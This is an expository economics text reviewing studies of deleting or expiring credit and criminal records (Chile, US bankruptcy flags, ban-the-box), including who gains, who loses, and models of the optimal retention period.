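Borrowing can fall without reducing surplus, because some loans cost more than they are worth. Liberman and colleagues therefore built a model with separate markets for the winners, whose average default cost is 6.9 percent, and the losers, whose average is 2.9 percent. They assumed that competition forces lenders to set rates equal to these costs. They used the measured changes in borrowing to estimate how demand responds to price, and the changes in default to estimate how costs change as more people borrow. When lenders cannot tell the markets apart, both face the rate at which pooled demand meets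 pooled cost, about 3.5 percent.

In the model, adverse selection within each market already kept lending too low before the deletion. The deletion raised the losers' rate, which worsened the shortfall and increased the lost surplus in their market by 106 percent. It lowered the winners' rate, which reduced the lost surplus in their market by 73 percent. Across both markets, the lost surplus rose by 66 percent.

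That figure measures how much the loss grew, but not how large it is. The published rates and loan amounts allow a rough estimate of its size. In the model, winners gain about 2.6 billion pesos and losers lose about 3.1 billion, a net loss of roughly 0.2 pesos for each peso gained. The paper gives the rates to a tenth of a percentage point, and that rounding alone could put the net loss anywhere from zero to about 0.4 pesos per peso gained.

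The 66 percent figure also depends on weak evidence of adverse selection within each market. Default rates moved in the direction that adverse selection predicts, but the changes were small enough to be due to chance. If there was no adverse selection within the markets, there was no loss before the deletion, and a percentage increase is meaningless. When Liberman and colleagues counted defaults over one year instead of six months, the increase was 42 percent.

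The model also assumes competition. If lenders charge more than their costs, borrowers must value credit more than the model assumes, since they pay the higher price. Deletion leaves surplus unchanged if lenders add 50 percent to costs for low-risk borrowers and twice that for high-risk ones, and increases it if the markups are much larger. Surplus falls over a wide range of lower markups, and Liberman and colleagues conclude they have no evidence that winners value the credit enough more than losers to offset the losses. But the median small loan cost 26 percent a year, far above the default rates in the model. Funding and administration must explain part of that gap, and the paper cannot show how much of the rest is profit.

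The model also leaves out the value of insurance to people who might default in the future and gains outside bank lending, such as the jobs that Swedish pawnshop customers found after their flags were removed. Liberman and colleagues describe their estimate as the price of providing those benefits.

### Court judgments and tax liens

The 2017 removal of public records from American credit files began as an attempt to correct errors. Consumer groups had complained that bureaus were attaching court judgments to the wrong people. Under a 2015 settlement with 31 state attorneys general, the three national credit bureaus agreed to stricter standards for public records. From July 2017, a civil judgment or tax lien had to come with a name, an address and a Social Security number or date of birth, and the bureaus had to update it every 90 days. No civil judgment met the standard, and only about half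 of the tax liens did. The bureaus removed the judgments and the liens that failed, then dropped the remaining liens in April 2018 but kept bankruptcies.

*The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (Fulford and Nagypál, 2020) measures who gained and who paid, using a sample of about five million credit files from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Just before the removal, 6.3 percent of files had a judgment or lien, compared with 11.8 percent among people with scores of 700 or below.

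The share of low-score consumers with a judgment on file varied between states, from 5 to 35 percent. Suing over a debt costs several times more in some states than in others, and some states let debt collectors file cases electronically. Fulford and Nagypál used this variation to identify who lost out when judgments were hidden, because having no judgment on file helps a consumer more in a state where judgments are common.

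Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of borrowers in each of two states are risky and that risky people are three times as likely as others to have a judgment. In the first state, 15 percent of risky people and 5 percent of others have one. In the second, 75 percent of risky people and 25 percent of others do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone without a judgment is risky is

first state: (0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 9.0 percent,

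second state: (0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 3.6 percent.

Once the judgments are gone, lenders assign everyone in both states a 10 percent risk. A person with a clean file then looks only slightly riskier than before in the first state, but almost three times as risky in the second.

A later version of *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports smaller gains for people who had a record removed than the 2020 version. After a year, they were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. The 2020 estimates were 2.3 and 1.3 points. In the later version, credit card limits and card debt both rose by 6 percent, which fits the American evidence that people soon use much of the new credit they get after their flags are removed.

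Among people who had no record to remove, credit fell in groups where judgments and liens had been common, relative to groups where they had been rare. In the 2020 version, one standard deviation more removals in a group lowered these people's card limits by 0.9 percent after a year, relative to less affected groups. Because the method compares heavily and lightly affected groups, it cannot show whether the heavily affected groups lost credit outright or gained less than the others.

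The later version finds no significant change in total credit. Fulford and Nagypál had estimated the total by comparing people with scores below and above 700, and they warned that this requires strong assumptions because lenders may have moved credit from one group to the other. In the 2020 results, people below 700 became less likely to have a card, but the average number of cards they held rose.

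The 2020 version of the paper concluded that credit had shifted towards people with higher scores, because judgments were most common among people with low scores. The later version finds that low-score consumers gained credit on balance, as did people in areas with a high share of African Americans. These findings seem to conflict, but both can be true if, within these groups, people whose judgments were removed gained more in total than people without judgments lost. In Chile, by contrast, poorer people without defaults lost more in total than poorer people with defaults gained.

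The removal also left about 11 percent of the people with a judgment or lien without a credit score. For 95 percent of those who lost their score, the record had been the only entry that could produce one. Almost none of them had a credit card or had recently applied for credit, so losing the score probably did them little harm.

Part of the gain in 2017 may have come from correcting mistakes, since a judgment attached to the wrong person would not have helped lenders predict that person's behaviour. If so, the removal is weaker evidence about the cost of hiding accurate records. Fulford and Nagypál did not separate accurate records from wrong ones.

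### Car loans and the three-cent estimate

*Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (Jansen, Nagel and colleagues, 2022) puts a dollar value on the routine removal of bankruptcy flags from American credit files. The study followed 865,499 people in TransUnion files and their new car loans for six months before and after removal. Credit scores rose by 17 points. The interest rate on car loans fell by 0.226 percentage points from 9.02 percent, and new car borrowing rose by $18 a month per person from $306.

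Former bankrupts who would have borrowed anyway gain the whole fall in price. People who borrow more only because the price fell value the extra borrowing at somewhere between the new price and the old one. If demand is a straight line, they gain half the fall in price on average on that extra borrowing, and the other half is lost because lending to them still costs as much as before.

Let d be the fall in the monthly payment for each dollar borrowed, and let Q₀ and Q₁ be average yearly borrowing per person before and after removal. The gain to former bankrupts and the surplus lost on their loans are

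gain = d × (Q₀ + Q₁) / 2,

loss = d × (Q₁ − Q₀) / 2.

On a five-year loan, the monthly payment fell from 2.077 to 2.066 percent of the amount borrowed, so d, the drop in monthly payment per dollar borrowed, is about 0.00011. Borrowing rose from $3,678 to about $3,892 a year. Each former bankrupt gains about $0.41 a month, or $23.75 over a loan after adjusting for the chance of default. For the roughly 800,000 people who lose a flag each year, the gain totals $19 million.

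The price change d cancels out when the loss is divided by the gain:

loss / gain = (3,892 − 3,678) / (3,892 + 3,678) ≈ 0.028.

The total loss is $598,000 a year, or about three cents per dollar transferred. About $540,000 of it comes from loans to former bankrupts, where less than three cents is lost for each dollar gained. The remaining $60,000 or so comes from people without a bankruptcy, a few of whom borrow less because they pay slightly more.

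The ratio of loss to gain is small because removing the flag changes prices and borrowing only slightly. If demand is a straight line, doubling the price change roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the loss. Jansen and colleagues suggest that policymakers compare the ratio with how much more they value a dollar held by a former bankrupt than a dollar held by anyone else. If they value it 10 percent more, they should accept a loss of up to ten cents for each dollar former bankrupts gain.

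The interest rates behind the ratio are estimates. TransUnion does not record rates, so Jansen and colleagues worked them out from scheduled loan payments, then used credit scores to predict a rate for everyone, including people who took out no loan. The measured fall in rates is therefore largely the fall that a higher score would normally bring, and a lender that looked beyond the score might have cut its rate by less. Because d cancels, an error of this kind would change the $19 million much more than the three cents.

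The sample contains only people who have had a bankruptcy flag, so Jansen and colleagues do not observe what anyone else paid. They infer the cost to others by assuming that competition leaves lenders with no profit, so someone must pay for any discount. They show that the answer would be the same if lenders did charge markups, as long as those markups stayed constant and all groups responded to prices in the same way.

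Their basic model also leaves out adverse selection within a group. It assumes that everyone in a group has the same chance of default, so when a higher rate makes some people borrow less, the average risk of those who remain does not change. Former bankrupts and other borrowers still share a pool after removal, as in the example of a hundred borrowers, but the pool cannot become much riskier because safe people leave. Jansen and colleagues extended the model to include adverse selection, using data on lenders' costs, and found little evidence that borrowers who accept higher rates are costlier to serve. Liberman and colleagues could not establish this for Chile either, so the two studies differ more in what they assume about selection than in what they found.

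### When lenders set prices above cost

The three-cent estimate assumes that lenders pass every cost and saving on to borrowers. But lenders with market power can also use customer information to find out who will accept a higher price. Hiding that information may then take money from lenders rather than from other borrowers.

Nelson (2025), in *Private Information and Price Regulation in the US Credit Card Market*, examined the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009. The Act limited card companies' ability to raise a customer's interest rate in response to new information, which has an effect on prices similar to that of hiding records. According to the study's 2023 abstract, published by Chicago Booth, the spread of prices fell by a third. Rates fell for risky customers and for those who were slow to react to prices, and rose for others. More than 30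 percent of the safest subprime borrowers (the lowest-risk people among those with poor credit scores) faced new prices higher than they were willing to pay.

These borrowers correspond to the ten who left the pool of a hundred. But average prices fell, and borrowers as a group were better off at every credit score level. So where lenders earn high markups, pooling can price out some safe borrowers and still leave borrowers as a whole with more surplus. The result may not carry over to Chile or to car loans, because lenders in a competitive market have no large markup to give up.

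### Why Chile and the United States differ

| | Chile, 2012 | US judgments and liens, 2017 | US bankruptcy flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 21 percent of adults, all at once | 6.3 percent of credit files, most at once | About 800,000 people a year |
| Age of records | Any age, if reported by December 2011 | About 3 years for the average unpaid record | 7 or 10 years |
| Loans studied | Unsecured bank credit | Cards, car loans and mortgages | Car loans |
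| Total borrowing | Fell by 3.5 percent | No significant change | Not measured |

Scale probably explains much of the gap. When a large share of the pool is in default, hiding the defaults changes the pool's average risk a lot, which changes the price for everyone else. In the model of Chile, the price halves for borrowers who gain from the deletion. For American car buyers who lose a bankruptcy flag, the rate falls by 2.5 percent of its earlier level. Since the loss grows with the square of the price change and the gain only in proportion to it, a large deletion should waste more for each dollar it transfers.

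The Chilean records were also more recent. The law hid defaults that people had not yet repaid, including some from December 2011. American bankruptcy flags are years old when they are removed, so the borrower has often had time to recover. Those flags still predict late payment, but people with old flags are less likely to default again soon than people with recent defaults, so lenders misprice a smaller risk when an old flag is hidden.

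A car lender can repossess the car, so a default costs the lender less than one on an unsecured loan, and the rate depends less on the borrower's record. If Jansen and colleagues had studied credit cards, the price change might have been larger, and so might the loss of three cents per dollar. Dobbie and colleagues found that card limits grew by almost half over the three years after flag removal, much more than the 6 percent rise in car borrowing. On the straight-line assumption, the loss on cards would be well above three cents per dollar, unless card lending was too low to begin with.

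Lenders in the two countries also had different amounts of time to adjust. American lenders have known for decades that a fixed number of bankruptcy flags expire every month, and they set prices accordingly, so people who have never gone bankrupt already pay slightly higher rates. Jansen and colleagues estimate what would change if flags never expired, and their estimate involves no shock to lenders. Chilean banks lost part of their information within weeks, and the study of their response covers only the first six months. The banks may have overreacted at first, then lent more once they learned how the hidden defaulters behaved. Swedish banks, which had several months' notice of a much smaller change, became only slightly stricter.

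The effect of a one-time deletion also fades as new defaults appear. Three years after the Chilean law, the number of people with a reported default had almost returned to its earlier level and was still rising. Many people whose records the law had hidden had defaulted again. The law could not have encouraged the defaults it hid, because they happened before Congress passed it. But Chile had now cleared its files twice in ten years. If people expect a third deletion, borrowers have less reason to keep up their payments and lenders have less reason to trust a clean file.

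## How long should a bad record last?

Congress chose its seven- and ten-year limits without working out how long a default helps to predict the next one. In models economists have built since, the best retention period depends on how fast people's risk changes, how much their own effort affects whether they repay, and how many borrowers are bad risks. Three of the models discussed here show that lenders can know too much about the past, but the reasons differ, as do the conclusions about whether good records should expire too.

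### How a record goes stale

Suppose people are either high-risk or low-risk, and only high-risk people default. Each year a high-risk person becomes low-risk with probability 0.2, perhaps by finding steady work, and a low-risk person becomes high-risk with probability 0.05. The two flows balance when 20 percent of people are high-risk, because 0.2 × 20 = 0.05 × 80.

Someone who defaults today is certainly high-risk. If h(t) is the chance that they are high-risk t years later, then

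h(t + 1) = 0.8 · h(t) + 0.05 · (1 − h(t)) = 0.05 + 0.75 · h(t).

Each year closes a quarter of the gap between h and the population's 20 percent, so

h(t) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75^t.

The chance is about 31 percent after seven years and 25 percent after ten.

This formula ignores what the person has done since the default. Suppose high-risk people default with probability 0.3 each year. By Bayes' rule, a year without a default changes the chance from h to

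0.7h / (0.7h + 1 − h).

One year after the default, this lowers the chance from 80 to 74 percent. The effect builds up because each clean year starts from a lower figure.

| Years since the default | High-risk, if nothing else is known | High-risk, if no default since | High-risk, same clean years and no earlier default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 74% | 15% |
| 3 | 54% | 35% | 10% |
| 7 | 31% | 11% | 8% |
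| 10 | 25% | 8% | 8% |

The gap between the last two columns is what a lender who can see the recent record still learns from the old default. It shrinks from 59 percentage points after one year to three points after seven years and about half a point after ten. If the person defaults again, the old default adds no information, because the new one already shows that they are high-risk.

If an old record predicts little, that alone doesn't justify a law requiring its deletion. A lender that knows this can give the record little weight, as Elul and Gottardi point out. The case for compulsory deletion needs a reason why lenders' sensible use of true information leads to a bad result.

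### Effort before and after a default

Elul and Gottardi find such a reason in borrowers' incentives. They model small entrepreneurs who must borrow to fund a new project each period. In their numerical example, a project costs 1 and pays 3 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Safe borrowers always succeed. Risky borrowers succeed 43 percent of the time if they work hard, which costs them 0.15, and 33 percent if they don't. Lenders see only the credit file, and each loan lasts one period.

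Lenders cannot tell a risky borrower with a clean file from a safe one, so both pay the same rate. A default reveals the risky borrower. Even if that person works hard, a lender needs 1 / 0.43 = 2.33 back from each success to break even, which leaves the borrower 0.67 of the project's return of 3. Hard work raises the chance of success by about ten percentage points, so it is worth only about 0.065 to the borrower, too little to justify the effort. The borrower therefore won't work hard, and a lender would then need slightly more than 3 to break even. No lender will finance this person again, even though the law has forgiven the debt.

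Elul and Gottardi introduce forgetting as a probability q that a default never enters the file. A risky borrower works hard if

c / (πh − πl) ≤ R − r + β · [v(after success) − q · v(now)].

Here c is the cost of effort, πh and πl are the chances of success with and without it, R is what the project pays, and r is the repayment. β is the weight on the future, and v is the value of being able to borrow later with a given file. A higher q makes the right-hand side smaller, because a failure then does the borrower less harm, and this weakens the incentive to avoid a first default.

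After a default, forgetting has the opposite effect. A borrower whose default stays on file has no future credit to protect and could at best borrow at 2.33. If the default is removed, the borrower rejoins the safe borrowers, and effort becomes more worthwhile because the borrower pays a lower r and again has a reputation to lose.

Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how burdensome effort is for risky borrowers. If it is very burdensome, they make little effort whatever the rule, every loan to them wastes money, and the best policy is to forget nothing. If effort is easy, they work hard and every extra loan to them adds to total surplus, so some forgetting always helps. Between these extremes, the share of safe borrowers matters. With enough of them, interest rates are low from the start and risky newcomers work hard on their first loan. With fewer, risky newcomers make little effort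 until a run of successes has lowered their rate, and forgetting gives them more rounds of low effort. Forgetting can still be worthwhile in that case if borrowers are patient and low effort wastes little.

In the example, only 5 percent of borrowers are safe, and the best probability of forgetting a default, q, is 0.635. Elul and Gottardi note that deleting a default after τ periods affects incentives much as forgetting it with probability β^τ would. With β at 0.95, a q of 0.635 corresponds to about nine periods. If a period were a year, that would be close to the American limit for bankruptcies, but the example's numbers are invented.

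These numbers also favor forgetting. A borrower who coasts returns 0.3333 × 3 = 0.9999 on average for each 1 invested, so mistaken loans cost society almost nothing. If they lost ten cents on the dollar, forgetting would be much harder to justify.

Elul and Gottardi fit part of the model to American data. Among people aged 20 to 25 who got a first credit card in 2004, 19 percent defaulted that year, and 13.7 percent of the rest defaulted the next year. These rates imply that 48 percent of the group were safe. But if the example's other numbers are kept, the model's formulas make it best to keep no credit records at all once about 46 percent of borrowers are safe. Elul and Gottardi regard that outcome as an extreme case. The fit cannot show whether keeping no records would be best in practice, because it does not measure the cost of effort.

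The model's case for forgetting also depends on default being partly bad luck. If hard work guaranteed success, only people who had not worked hard would default, and forgetting would never help. The model assumes that only risky borrowers need a reason to work hard. If safe borrowers did too, the higher rate they pay when pooled with risky borrowers would weaken their effort. Finally, a borrower's type never changes in the model, so a ten-year-old default is as informative as a new one. The case for forgetting therefore does not depend on old records becoming less informative.

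The evidence on incentives is thin. In Sweden, pawnshop borrowers with the shorter retention period defaulted more often afterwards, although selection may explain this. Bos and Nakamura also apply a test from Elul and Gottardi's model, in which a shorter period can raise welfare only if more people have clean files, more people get credit and total credit grows. Sweden seems to meet these conditions, but it might also meet them if the extra loans were bad, and Bos and Nakamura could not weigh the cost of defaults against the value of credit. The rule can affect borrowers' effort only if they know it, and few of the former bankrupts whom Gross and colleagues surveyed could name the year their flag would be removed.

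Some countries link deletion to repayment. Bos and Nakamura report that Norway and Finland remove an arrear as soon as the person pays the debt. Unlike a fixed period, this gives defaulters a reason to repay. Elul and Gottardi consider a similar bargain, in which the lender agrees not to report a default if the borrower repays in full. They expect it to bring some of the benefits of forgetting, but only for people who can find the money.

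### Why lenders would not forget by themselves

Suppose one lender in a competitive market ignored old defaults. In the earlier pool of a hundred borrowers, 80 cost a lender 5 percent and 20 cost 15 percent, so this lender would offer everyone 7 percent. Its rivals would still see the defaults and offer the 80 safe borrowers 5 percent. The first lender would be left with the other 20, lending at 7 percent to people who cost it 15 percent.

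Elul and Gottardi also conclude that forgetting has to come from regulation. In their model, a lender loses money on a known defaulter at any interest rate. The borrower gains from a fresh start by being pooled with people who haven't defaulted, and that pooling lasts only if no lender can see the default.

Lenders withhold some information to protect their profits. Guttman-Kenney and Shahidinejad (2025), in *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets*, found that the share of American credit card records that included payment amounts fell by 53 percentage points between 2013 and 2022, while sharing did not fall for other kinds of credit. Lenders can use payment amounts to tell which customers spend heavily, which earns fees from shops, and which carry a balance, which earns interest. Card companies stopped sharing the data to make it harder for rivals to target their best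 customers, though each company can still see its own data.

The argument applies less to the firms that run the record system. In *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2021) show that a monopoly intermediary that charged a fee on each transaction would choose the retention rules that are best for society, because it could collect the whole gain in fees. They mention that in 2008 eBay changed its sellers' reputation indicator to count only the past year's feedback. Credit bureaus differ because they earn money by selling files to lenders. The American bureaus did drop small medical debts without a law requiring it, but those debts hardly improved lenders' predictions.

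### When permanent records end lending

Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's own case for forgetting doesn't depend on effort. They describe a market where sellers' quality changes at random. Buyers learn a seller's quality only after a purchase, then leave good or bad feedback. In a credit market, the sellers are borrowers, the buyers are lenders, and the feedback is a record of repayment or default.

In the earlier two-state example, 80 percent of people are good risks, who return $1.20 for each dollar lent, and the rest return nothing. A dollar lent to a random person returns 0.8 × $1.20 = $0.96 on average, so lenders refuse anyone they know nothing about. They lend only to people whose chance of being a good risk is at least 1 / 1.20, or about 83 percent.

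After a default, the chance that the person is a good risk t years later is

0.8 × (1 − 0.75^t),

which is one minus the h(t) of the earlier example. It climbs towards 80 percent but never passes it, so a person with a permanent default record never gets another loan. Everyone who is a good risk today will at some point become a bad one, borrow, default and join the excluded. Even if lenders began with perfect information about every borrower, lending would dwindle to nothing.

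A loan to someone with an old default shows whether that person has recovered, and later lenders can use that information. But the first lender bears the expected loss alone, so each lender sensibly refuses to make the loan.

Deleting old defaults solves the problem by mixing recovered and unrecovered defaulters with good borrowers whose files are also blank. The rule works if the mixture is good enough for lenders to break even. Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo find that the best policy deletes a default when the person's chance of being a good risk reaches some level z, which happens after

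T = (1/φ) · ln(μ / (μ − z)).

Here μ is the share of good risks in the population and φ is the speed at which people's risk changes. In the example, μ is 0.8, and φ is 0.29 because e^(−0.29) is about 0.75.

If each person looks for a loan about once a year, their formulas give a best z of 63 percent and a best retention period of 5.3 years for a default. At that point, a lender that knew about the default would expect to lose 25 cents on each dollar. Deletion still benefits society because it identifies recovered borrowers, who then get profitable loans for years. A longer period would shut out more of them, and a shorter one would let in too many bad risks.

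Good records must expire much sooner, within about 20 months in this example. Borrowers with a visible good record don't have blank files, so the longer good records last, the fewer good risks remain among people with blank files. If good records lasted five years, only about 68 percent of people with blank files would be good risks, even if lenders served them all. Lenders need 83 percent, so they would refuse everyone with a blank file, and people whose defaults had expired still couldn't borrow.

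A bad record shuts a person out for a fixed time, while a good one leads to another loan, which produces another good record. A reliable borrower can therefore stay out of the pool of people with no record for much longer than any single record lasts. In the published version of *Memory and Markets*, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo (2024) still conclude that bad records should be deleted sufficiently late and good ones sufficiently early.

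The total collapse happens only in a market where the average borrower is not worth lending to. If the average borrower is worth lending to, people with blank files can get loans under a wide range of rules, though the best policy still deletes old defaults. The result therefore applies better to high-risk lending than to mainstream credit. The main version of the model also ignores effort. When Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo let people improve their chances of being a good risk through effort, the results held as long as the effort required was modest, but fewer retention rules worked.

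Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's advice on good records contradicts Elul and Gottardi's finding that deleting successes never helps. In Elul and Gottardi's model a person's type is fixed, so deleting a success only weakens the reward for effort. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, risk changes and lenders must keep testing people, so keeping good records for a long time does harm because it makes the people without records a riskier group. American practice is closer to Elul and Gottardi's view, since bureaus can report good accounts indefinitely and scoring formulas reward old ones. For countries where lending is risky, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo suggest that the rules in France and New Zealand may be safer than those in Australia or the United States. The deletions that economists have measured in Sweden, Chile and the United States removed only bad records, so they cannot show which view is right.

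*Credit Bureau Policy and Sustainable Reputation Effects in Credit Markets* (Vercammen, 1995), an earlier paper, also argued for limiting what lenders know about good borrowers. People repay partly to build a reputation, but once lenders have seen a long good record, one default hardly changes their opinion, and the borrower has less incentive to be careful. Showing lenders only a limited history preserves that incentive. Elul and Gottardi object that Vercammen's conclusions rest on an approximate solution to one numerical example. The argument also fits American law poorly, because the law removes only bad records and Vercammen's worry is about reputations that are too good.

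### An estimated model of American credit

The three models so far show what can happen under assumed numbers. Blattner, Hartwig and Nelson (2022), in *Information Design in Consumer Credit Markets*, estimate theirs from TransUnion files on a random 10 percent sample of Americans with credit records. They focus on more than 30 million adults who do not use formal credit, many of whom face what the paper calls a no-history trap. Lenders charge people without a history a high price because the group includes many bad risks, and people who refuse that price never build a history.

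In the model, each person has a level of demand for credit and a level of risk. Each period, both levels equal a fixed fraction of their previous value, plus a constant and a random shock. The shocks to demand and risk can be correlated, so the people who most want credit may also be the most likely to default, which produces adverse selection. A person borrows if the benefit, minus the price and any resulting rise in future prices, exceeds the benefit of not borrowing. Lenders see only each person's history, and competition lowers the price for each history to the average default cost of borrowers with that history. The model is in balance when these choices keep the mix of people and histories the same each period.

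In the model, a period lasts three and a half years, and a history covers two periods, to match the American seven-year limit. Each history records whether the person had unsecured debt, such as a card balance, in each period and whether their delinquency was absent, mild or severe. Blattner and colleagues searched for the parameters that best reproduced how often people with each history borrow and default. The fit is close for common histories. Among people who had borrowed in both periods without a missed payment, the model predicts that 70.9 percent will borrow again and pay on time, and the actual figure is 70.2 percent. The fit is worse for rare histories, such as those of people who had recently stopped borrowing.

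They then compared the American system with two imaginary ones, in which lenders know either nothing about borrowers or everything.

| | No credit records | Current system | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| People priced out although a loan would be worth its cost | About 55% | Over 40% | None |
| Total surplus, relative to full information | About 85% | About 95% | 100% |

Without credit reporting, 15 percent of surplus would be lost, and reporting recovers about two-thirds of that loss. It reduces exclusion by a smaller proportion, because many of the people it still leaves out value a loan only slightly more than it costs to provide. Few people borrow when they should not.

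Credit reporting helps some people and hurts others. If the records disappeared, recent borrowers who had paid on time would lose. Recent borrowers with a past default would gain, as would people with no default who had not borrowed recently. Lending would not collapse, which suggests that American credit as a whole is far from the market in Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's main result.

A shorter retention period falls between the current system and no records. It would put some past defaulters in the same group as safer borrowers, which would raise the price for that group and drive some safe people out. Economists call this unraveling. But if good records became shorter too, a larger number of reliable people would have little or no history, so the price for newcomers would fall. According to the abstract, shorter histories would cause some unraveling and help people escape the no-history trap.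 According to the introduction, the efficiency cost is modest but this work is preliminary, and the results section covers only the two extremes. This finding is therefore weaker than the two-thirds figure.

That figure comes from a simplified version of the model that does not yet use the price changes caused by flag removal, which Blattner and colleagues regard as their best source of evidence. The results therefore depend heavily on the assumption that demand and risk follow a bell-shaped distribution. The model also assumes that lenders earn no profit. If they earn markups, as Nelson's findings on the American card market suggest, removing information could harm borrowers less than the model implies.

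In Blattner and colleagues' model, nobody defaults by choice, so the retention period cannot affect how hard people try to repay. They defend this assumption with studies in which default depends mostly on whether people have cash now, and they add that people who default face debt collectors and social stigma before their credit file hurts them. If they are right, the incentive effects in Elul and Gottardi's model are small, and early deletion would neither encourage default as much as critics fear nor restore effort as much as supporters hope.

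The most useful estimate for setting a retention period is how long risk lasts. Blattner and colleagues find that a person carries 73 percent of their risk level from one three-and-a-half-year period to the next, or about 91 percent a year, against 75 percent in the two-state example. If risk fades at this slower rate and the share of people at high risk stays at 20 percent, the chance that a defaulter is high-risk after seven years is 63 percent instead of 31. If those seven years were clean, the chance is 24 percent, compared with under 5 percent for someone with the same clean years and no earlier default. With the other numbers unchanged, Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's formula gives a best retention period of about ten years instead of five. The conversion is rough, because the estimate describes a continuous scale of risk and the example has only two levels.

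The two rates can be checked against the removed bankruptcy flags that Dobbie and colleagues studied. In the fast version of the example, a person with a seven-year-old default and a clean record since is 1.2 times as likely to default in the next year as someone with no earlier default. In the slow version, that person is four times as likely. Former bankrupts whose flags had just been removed were about 1.3 times as likely as others with the same credit score to fall behind on a credit card over three years, and almost twice as likely to fall behind on a mortgage. Those ratios are closer to the fast version, but the study compared people with the same score, not the same clean record, and a score may already reflect some of the lasting risk.

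## Do criminal records and hiring checks show the same pattern?

Employers also use old records to judge applicants, and AI systems influence hiring as well as lending. As in the credit studies, research on criminal records and employer credit checks finds that when decision makers can no longer see a record, people who never had one but resemble those who did can be worse off. The gains look different from those in credit. Clearing charges and convictions that are years old has done almost nothing for ordinary employment, and hiding convictions at the start of hiring helped white applicants far more than Black ones.

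### Fifteen thousand invented applicants

"Ban the box" laws, named for the box that job applicants tick if they have a conviction, stop employers from including that question on the application form. Employers can still check later, after the first interview in New Jersey and after a conditional job offer in New York City.

Both places extended the rule to private employers in 2015. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), Agan and Starr sent nearly 15,000 online applications to restaurants and shops there, before and after the laws took effect. The applicants were fictional men aged 21 or 22. Each employer received applications in pairs, one with a distinctly Black name and one with a distinctly white name. Agan and Starr randomly varied whether each applicant had a felony conviction, a one-year gap in employment, and a GED (an equivalency certificate)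 instead of a high school diploma.

Employers that asked about convictions called back 8.2 percent of men with a conviction and 13.4 percent of men without one. Each conviction was for a single non-violent drug or property offence more than two years old.

The racial gap in callbacks grew after ban-the-box laws led employers to remove the criminal record question from job applications. *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary from J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomized trials, reports that these employers called back 10.7 percent of Black applicants before the laws, and the rate for white applicants was 0.8 percentage points higher. After they removed the question, they called back 10.4 percent of Black applicants, and the rate for white applicants was 4.4 points higher. The published version, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial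 Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018), reports that white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than Black applicants before the change and 43 percent more after.

Many employers had never asked about convictions, so the laws did not change their forms. Agan and Starr used them to remove seasonal and other changes in hiring. In the 2016 draft's raw figures, the gap between white and Black callback rates rose from 0.8 to 4.0 points at employers that dropped the box and fell by about 0.5 points at the others:

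effect = (4.0 − 0.8) − (−0.5) = 3.7 points.

Agan and Starr could not check whether the gap had moved in parallel at the two sets of employers before the laws took effect, but only about four months separated the two rounds of applications. The result is not very precise, and chance alone would produce an effect this large about one time in 25.

The draft also splits callbacks by criminal record. Callbacks rose 1.3 points at employers whose forms did not change, so the last column subtracts that rise.

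| Applicant | Callbacks with the box | Callbacks without it | Change beyond the general rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, no conviction | 13.8% | 15.0% | −0.1 points |
| White, felony conviction | 8.8% | 15.0% | +4.9 points |
| Black, no conviction | 12.7% | 11.0% | −3.0 points |
| Black, felony conviction | 8.4% | 11.0% | +1.3 points |

### What employers seem to have guessed

Agan and Starr's explanation is that employers who cannot see a record guess from race. The callback rates give a rough idea of the guess. Suppose an employer believes that a share g of a group has convictions, and calls the group back at the average of its two old rates:

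callback rate = (1 − g) × rate without a conviction + g × rate with one.

Without the general rise, the later callback rates are 13.7 percent for white applicants and 9.7 percent for Black applicants. Solving for g, the share of applicants whom employers guess have a record, gives about 2 percent for white applicants and 70 percent for Black applicants. In the national survey that Agan and Starr used, 24.7 percent of white men and 29.4 percent of Black men aged 18 to 25 without a degree had a criminal conviction. The calculation is crude, because an employer with a strict cutoff might reject many people over a small difference in perceived risk. But employers' guesses would have to be badly wrong for averaging to produce such a gap.

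The GED results also suggest that employers guess badly about who has a criminal record. In the same survey, 43 percent of young men with a GED had a conviction by age 25, against 18 percent of those with a diploma. A GED is therefore a much better predictor of a conviction than race, yet employers gave it no significant weight, even after they removed the box from their applications.

Plain prejudice could explain part of the pattern. If some employers reject all Black applicants and anyone with a record, removing the box helps only white men with convictions. That would not explain why Black men without convictions lost callbacks.

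If convictions were as common among applicants as in the survey, the changes in the table would lower the average Black callback rate by about 1.7 percentage points and raise the white rate by about 1.1. But a callback may not lead to a job, and early studies of employment data disagreed about the effects of ban-the-box laws. Agan and Starr report that one study found fewer Black and Hispanic men in work after the laws, while another found more Black men in work. Both studies mainly covered laws for public employers.

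### When old charges and convictions expire

Background-check companies, like credit bureaus, must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act. For jobs paying less than $75,000, they may not report a charge that is more than seven years old and did not lead to a conviction. Federal law sets no time limit on reporting convictions. In Maryland, however, employers may not request convictions more than seven years old for jobs paying less than $20,000, and one major background-check company leaves them out for every Maryland job unless the employer asks otherwise.

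*Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024; final version in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, 2026) uses these limits much as Dobbie and colleagues used bankruptcy flags. The study links court records from Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and one Texas county to federal tax records. Its main samples cover roughly 200,000 people whose charges never led to a conviction and 540,000 people with convictions.

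Employment fell sharply after a first charge. Six years after a misdemeanor charge that did not lead to a conviction, the share of people with any wages was still about 6 percentage points lower than two years before the charge. After a felony conviction, it was 10 to 20 points lower. Prison accounts for some of the drop after a felony conviction, and addiction or illness may contribute to both drops.

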